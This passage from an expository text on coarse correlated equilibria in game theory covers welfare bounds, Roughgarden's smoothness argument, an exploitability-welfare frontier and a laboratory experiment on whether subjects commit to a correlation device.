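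Suppose the mediator picks (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Centre) with equal probability. If player 2 always played Right, they would win the bet half the time and expect 0, the same as from committing to the mediator's pick. Player 1 expects (k + 1)/2 and could only lose by deviating. The distribution is therefore a CCE with a total payoff of (k + 1)/2. It is not a CE, because on hearing "Left", player 2 would infer that player 1 was playing Top and switch to Right. The best CE always picks (Bottom, Centre), for a total of 1, compared with 50 for the best CCE when k = 99. Player 1 receives the whole gain, because player 2 gets 0 in both cases.

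### Lower payoffs than any Nash equilibrium

In the coordination game with penalised duplicates, a duplicate harms only the player who uses it. Suppose it also lowers the other player's payoff by h. Committing and staying out then both pay h less, so the players' incentives do not change and the distribution over duplicates remains a CCE for c up to 1/2. Each player now gets 1 − c − h.

In this game's Nash equilibria, each player gets 1, or 1/2 if both toss a coin between A and B. With c = 1/3 and h = 2, each player gets −4/3 in the CCE, and increasing h can make this payoff arbitrarily low. The CEs never use the duplicates, so a player can always get at least 1/2 by choosing the better of A and B.

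A CCE can also harm someone who is not a player, such as the seller in an auction. Kolumbus and Nisan describe an auction in which two bidders each value an item at 1. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss decides ties. In every Nash equilibrium and every CE, the price is close to 1. But suppose a mediator picks 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability and has both bidders bid that amount. Each bidder's expected payoff is then about 0.271. Switching to a fixed bid would earn a bidder just under 0.27 at best, so this is a CCE. The seller receives about 0.46 on average, less than half the Nash equilibrium price.

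In some CCEs, the bidder who values the item less can win, which reduces the total benefit from the sale. However, if two bidders use mean-based no-regret algorithms and their average play converges, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays close to the other bidder's value.

In some games, even the worst CCE cannot be very bad. In Roughgarden's game, four players each choose one of six roads, and a player's cost is the number of players on their road. Whatever the joint distribution, a player's three opponents average half a player per road, so at least one road has an expected cost of at most 3/2 for that player. No player's expected cost in a CCE can be higher than that, and 3/2 is also the expected cost in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

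Roughgarden's *smoothness* argument uses the same idea to limit the players' total cost. Let a* be the action profile with the lowest total cost, C*, and let C(a) be the total cost at a. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ below 1, if every profile a satisfies

Σ_i c_i(a*_i, a_-i) ≤ λC* + μC(a).

Each term on the left is what player i would pay after switching alone from a to their action in a*. In a CCE, no player can lower their expected cost by committing to a*_i. Adding up these conditions over the players gives

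C(σ) ≤ λC* + μC(σ), and so C(σ) ≤ λC*/(1 − μ),

where C(σ) is the expected total cost. The proof uses one fixed deviation per player, so it applies to every CCE as well as to Nash equilibria.

Suppose each player chooses a route made up of one or more roads, and the cost of using a road is the number of players on it. If z players use a road under a and y use it under a*, each of those y players would have a cost of at most z + 1 on that road if they alone switched to their route in a*. These costs add up to at most y(z + 1), which is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² because y and z are whole numbers. Adding over the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the total cost of any CCE is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. Some games of this type have a pure Nash equilibrium that reaches this limit, so the guarantee for CCEs is as good as the one for pure Nash equilibria.

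For an ε-CCE with n players, the limit becomes 2.5C* + 1.5nε, so a small gap raises it only slightly. The argument does not help in the game with harmful duplicates. No fixed λ and μ work for every h there, because the worst CCE keeps getting worse as h grows while the best outcome stays the same.

### How much payoff can a larger gap buy?

In many games, the outcomes with the highest total payoff are not CCEs, but in some of these outcomes players could gain only a little by deviating. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) measures the trade-off between total payoff and the incentive to deviate with the *exploitability-welfare frontier*. For each ε, the frontier gives the highest expected total payoff of any ε-CCE, with each player's payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

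In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual loyalty gives each player 0.6 and mutual betrayal gives each 0.2. If only one player betrays, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. The only exact CCE is mutual betrayal, with a total payoff of 0.4. If a mediator instead picks one player at random to betray and tells the other to stay loyal, the total rises to 1 and each player expects 0.5. A player who ignored the mediator and always betrayed would get 1 half the time and 0.2 half the time, for an average of 0.6, so the CCE gap is 0.1.

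We can work out the rest of this frontier by comparing how much each outcome adds to the total payoff with how much it adds to the gap. Starting from mutual betrayal, letting one randomly chosen player betray alone raises the total most per unit of gap. Each 0.01 of gap adds 0.06 to the total until the gap reaches 0.1. After that, only mutual loyalty can raise the total further, and each 0.01 of gap adds less than 0.007.

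| Largest gap allowed | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total payoff | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier consists of straight segments and never gets steeper as ε rises. This is because mixing an ε-CCE and an ε′-CCE in equal parts gives a distribution whose gap is at most the average of ε and ε′, and whose total payoff is the average of theirs. It follows that some ε-CCE always reaches at least a share ε of the highest possible total. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees only 10%, while the prisoner's dilemma reaches 83%. In other games, allowing a larger gap does not raise the total. In the stag hunt, where hunters do best by cooperating, one Nash equilibrium already has the highest total.

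The frontier starts at the best exact CCE, which is NP-hard to find in many large games, including congestion and polymatrix games. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient when the network of players who affect one another is close to a tree. It weighs the largest individual gain from deviating against the total payoff the players give up, and adjusts the weights until the gap meets the target.

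The frontier also shows how much a penalty for opting out could raise the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 0.1 would make the random choice of betrayer an exact CCE, increasing the total from 0.4 to 1.

### Would people commit to a device?

A better CCE is useful only if people are willing to commit to it. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, tested this in a laboratory with the following version of Moulin and Vial's game.

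| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y | Player 2: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

(A, X) is the only Nash equilibrium and the only CE, and players can find it by repeatedly removing dominated actions. The experimenters offered a device that picked (A, X), (B, Y) or (C, Z) with equal probability. Each player expects 10/3 if both commit to the device, and at most 8/3 if they alone stay out, so the device is a CCE with a higher expected payoff than the Nash equilibrium.

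The experiment had 264 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Lancaster University, each in one of seven treatments. They played 20 rounds and were paid £1 per point for two rounds drawn at random. In the main treatment, subjects met a new randomly chosen partner each round and decided whether to let the computer choose for them. If only one of them did, the computer drew that subject's action from the device and the other chose freely.

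In one further treatment, subjects kept the same partner throughout, and in another they played four games with different payoffs. In two lottery treatments, subjects played no game and instead chose between a sure £3 and an equal chance of £2, £3 or £5. They chose for themselves alone in one, and for themselves and a partner in the other, where the partner got £5 when the subject got £2 and £2 when the subject got £5.

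| Treatment | Subjects | Share of choices accepting | Pairs in which both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, new partner each round | 48 | 22% | 6.5% |
| Device, same partner | 24 | 17% | 9.2% |
| Device, four games | 24 | 21% | 4.6% |
| Lottery for a pair | 24 | 66% | – |
| Lottery for oneself | 48 | 71% | – |

Most subjects rejected the device but accepted a lottery over the same payoffs. In the main treatment, acceptance fell over time, and when both partners rejected the device, they played (A, X) 78% of the time. Subjects who played without any device reached (A, X) 90% of the time. In the remaining treatment, the device only made suggestions, and subjects mostly played (A, X) whether or not the device suggested it.

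The lottery results make aversion to risk and to unequal outcomes less likely explanations, since subjects who accepted the individual lottery were not too averse to risk, and those who accepted the paired lottery tolerated unequal outcomes. Georgalos and colleagues therefore favour an explanation based on what subjects expected of their partners. Committing is an equilibrium, but so is rejecting the device and playing (A, X). The next table gives the expected payoffs if these are the only two options.

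| | Partner commits | Partner rejects and plays Nash |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| **Reject and play Nash** | 8/3 | 3 |

Committing has a higher expected payoff than rejecting only if the partner is at least 2/3 likely to commit. Rejecting is therefore the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the better choice for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to commit or reject. At the main treatment's 22% acceptance rate, the expected payoff was about 2.0 from committing and 2.9 from rejecting, so rejecting the device was a good response to how others behaved. Subjects were about 16 percentage points more likely to commit if their partner in the previous round had committed.

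Risk dominance alone does not explain all the results. Georgalos and colleagues' payoffs in the other three games imply thresholds of 2/3, 1/2 and 4/9. In the game with the 4/9 threshold, committing is the risk-dominant choice, and it pays 22/3 instead of 5 if both commit. Yet acceptance did not differ systematically between the games. Each subject played all four, so subjects may have carried their expectations over from one game to the next. This treatment also had only two groups of twelve, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

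The experiment tested whether subjects would coordinate on a CCE, but not whether a subject would commit when sure that the partner had. A treatment in which subjects saw their partner commit first would separate distrust of the partner from dislike of the device. The lotteries do not separate the two, because their alternative was a sure £3, while a subject who alone rejected the device could expect only 8/3.

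The choice of game also favoured the Nash equilibrium, which was easy to find and gave both players the same payoff. Georgalos and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a game whose only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed and pays each player 5/3, while the device pays one player 3 and the other 2. Each player uses all three actions equally often both in that equilibrium and under the device. A player who committed would still expect 5/3 if the partner rejected the device and played the Nash strategy, so committing would be much less risky than in the original game.
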